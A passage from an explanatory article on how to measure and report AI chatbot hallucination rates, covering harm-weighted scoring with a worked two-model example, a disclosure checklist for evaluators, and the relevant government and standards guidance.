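Both also have to come from answers like those in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample. If the grader makes more mistakes on legal questions than on recipes, the evaluator should correct each category's hallucination rate before averaging the rates.

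### Weighting by harm

A hallucination rate for the typical user counts a wrong film date and a wrong medicine dose equally. Some evaluators may want to give the wrong dose more weight, but that is a value judgment, and they can't derive the weights from usage data.

Suppose 5% of prompts are about health. Model J hallucinates on 2% of those and 6% of the rest, while model K hallucinates on 6% of health prompts and 3% of the rest.

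| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| hallucination rate | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| harm per 100 prompts, health error counts 10 times | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| harm per 100 prompts, health error counts 20 times | 7.7 | 8.9 |

K has the lower hallucination rate. It also does less harm than J if a health error is ten times as bad as an ordinary error, but more harm if a health error is twenty times as bad. The two do equal harm at about 14 times. Publishing that threshold is more useful than publishing only one weighted score, because a hospital and a quiz app can then each judge how bad a health error is.

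The weighted scores also aren't percentages of anything, so they aren't hallucination rates. An evaluator who uses harm weights should also report the unweighted rate.

### What an evaluator should disclose

Readers can interpret a hallucination rate, and often convert it, if the evaluator publishes the following:

- the model version, the date, and whether it could search
- where the prompts came from, including their languages and period, and which users were left out
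- every selection rule, the number of prompts each removed, and any model whose errors influenced the choice
- the definition of a hallucination, the denominator, and the treatment of abstentions
- the number of prompts and errors of each kind, with any weights
- the grader's two error rates, measured on a stated sample
- the margin of error, and how the evaluator allowed for groups of related questions

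The counts for each kind of prompt are especially useful because a reader can apply different weights to them without running the test again. A developer can publish these counts without publishing the prompts, which avoids exposing private conversations or leaking test questions.

Existing guidance covers parts of this list. The International Network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, to report this, and to acknowledge what the test leaves out. It also recommends making test conditions as close to real use as is practical. But the guidance is mainly for tests of capability. It excludes the interpretation of results, as well as tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which arguably include most measurements of hallucination.

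The guidance also notes that the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning results carry over from the test to real conditions. An unadjusted SimpleQA score would not meet that standard as evidence about ordinary use.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026, on a draft of more detailed practices. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the practices are voluntary, and the last of their three stages covers analysis and reporting. *EvalCards* (2025) also proposes a standard reporting format.

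For the chatbot in the first example, a short public statement could read: "In September 2026, with search on, 5.5% of responses contained a major factual error (margin of error 1.7 points). We tested 1,000 English text prompts and weighted them to match ChatGPT's mix of topics in July 2025. We did not test images or other languages."
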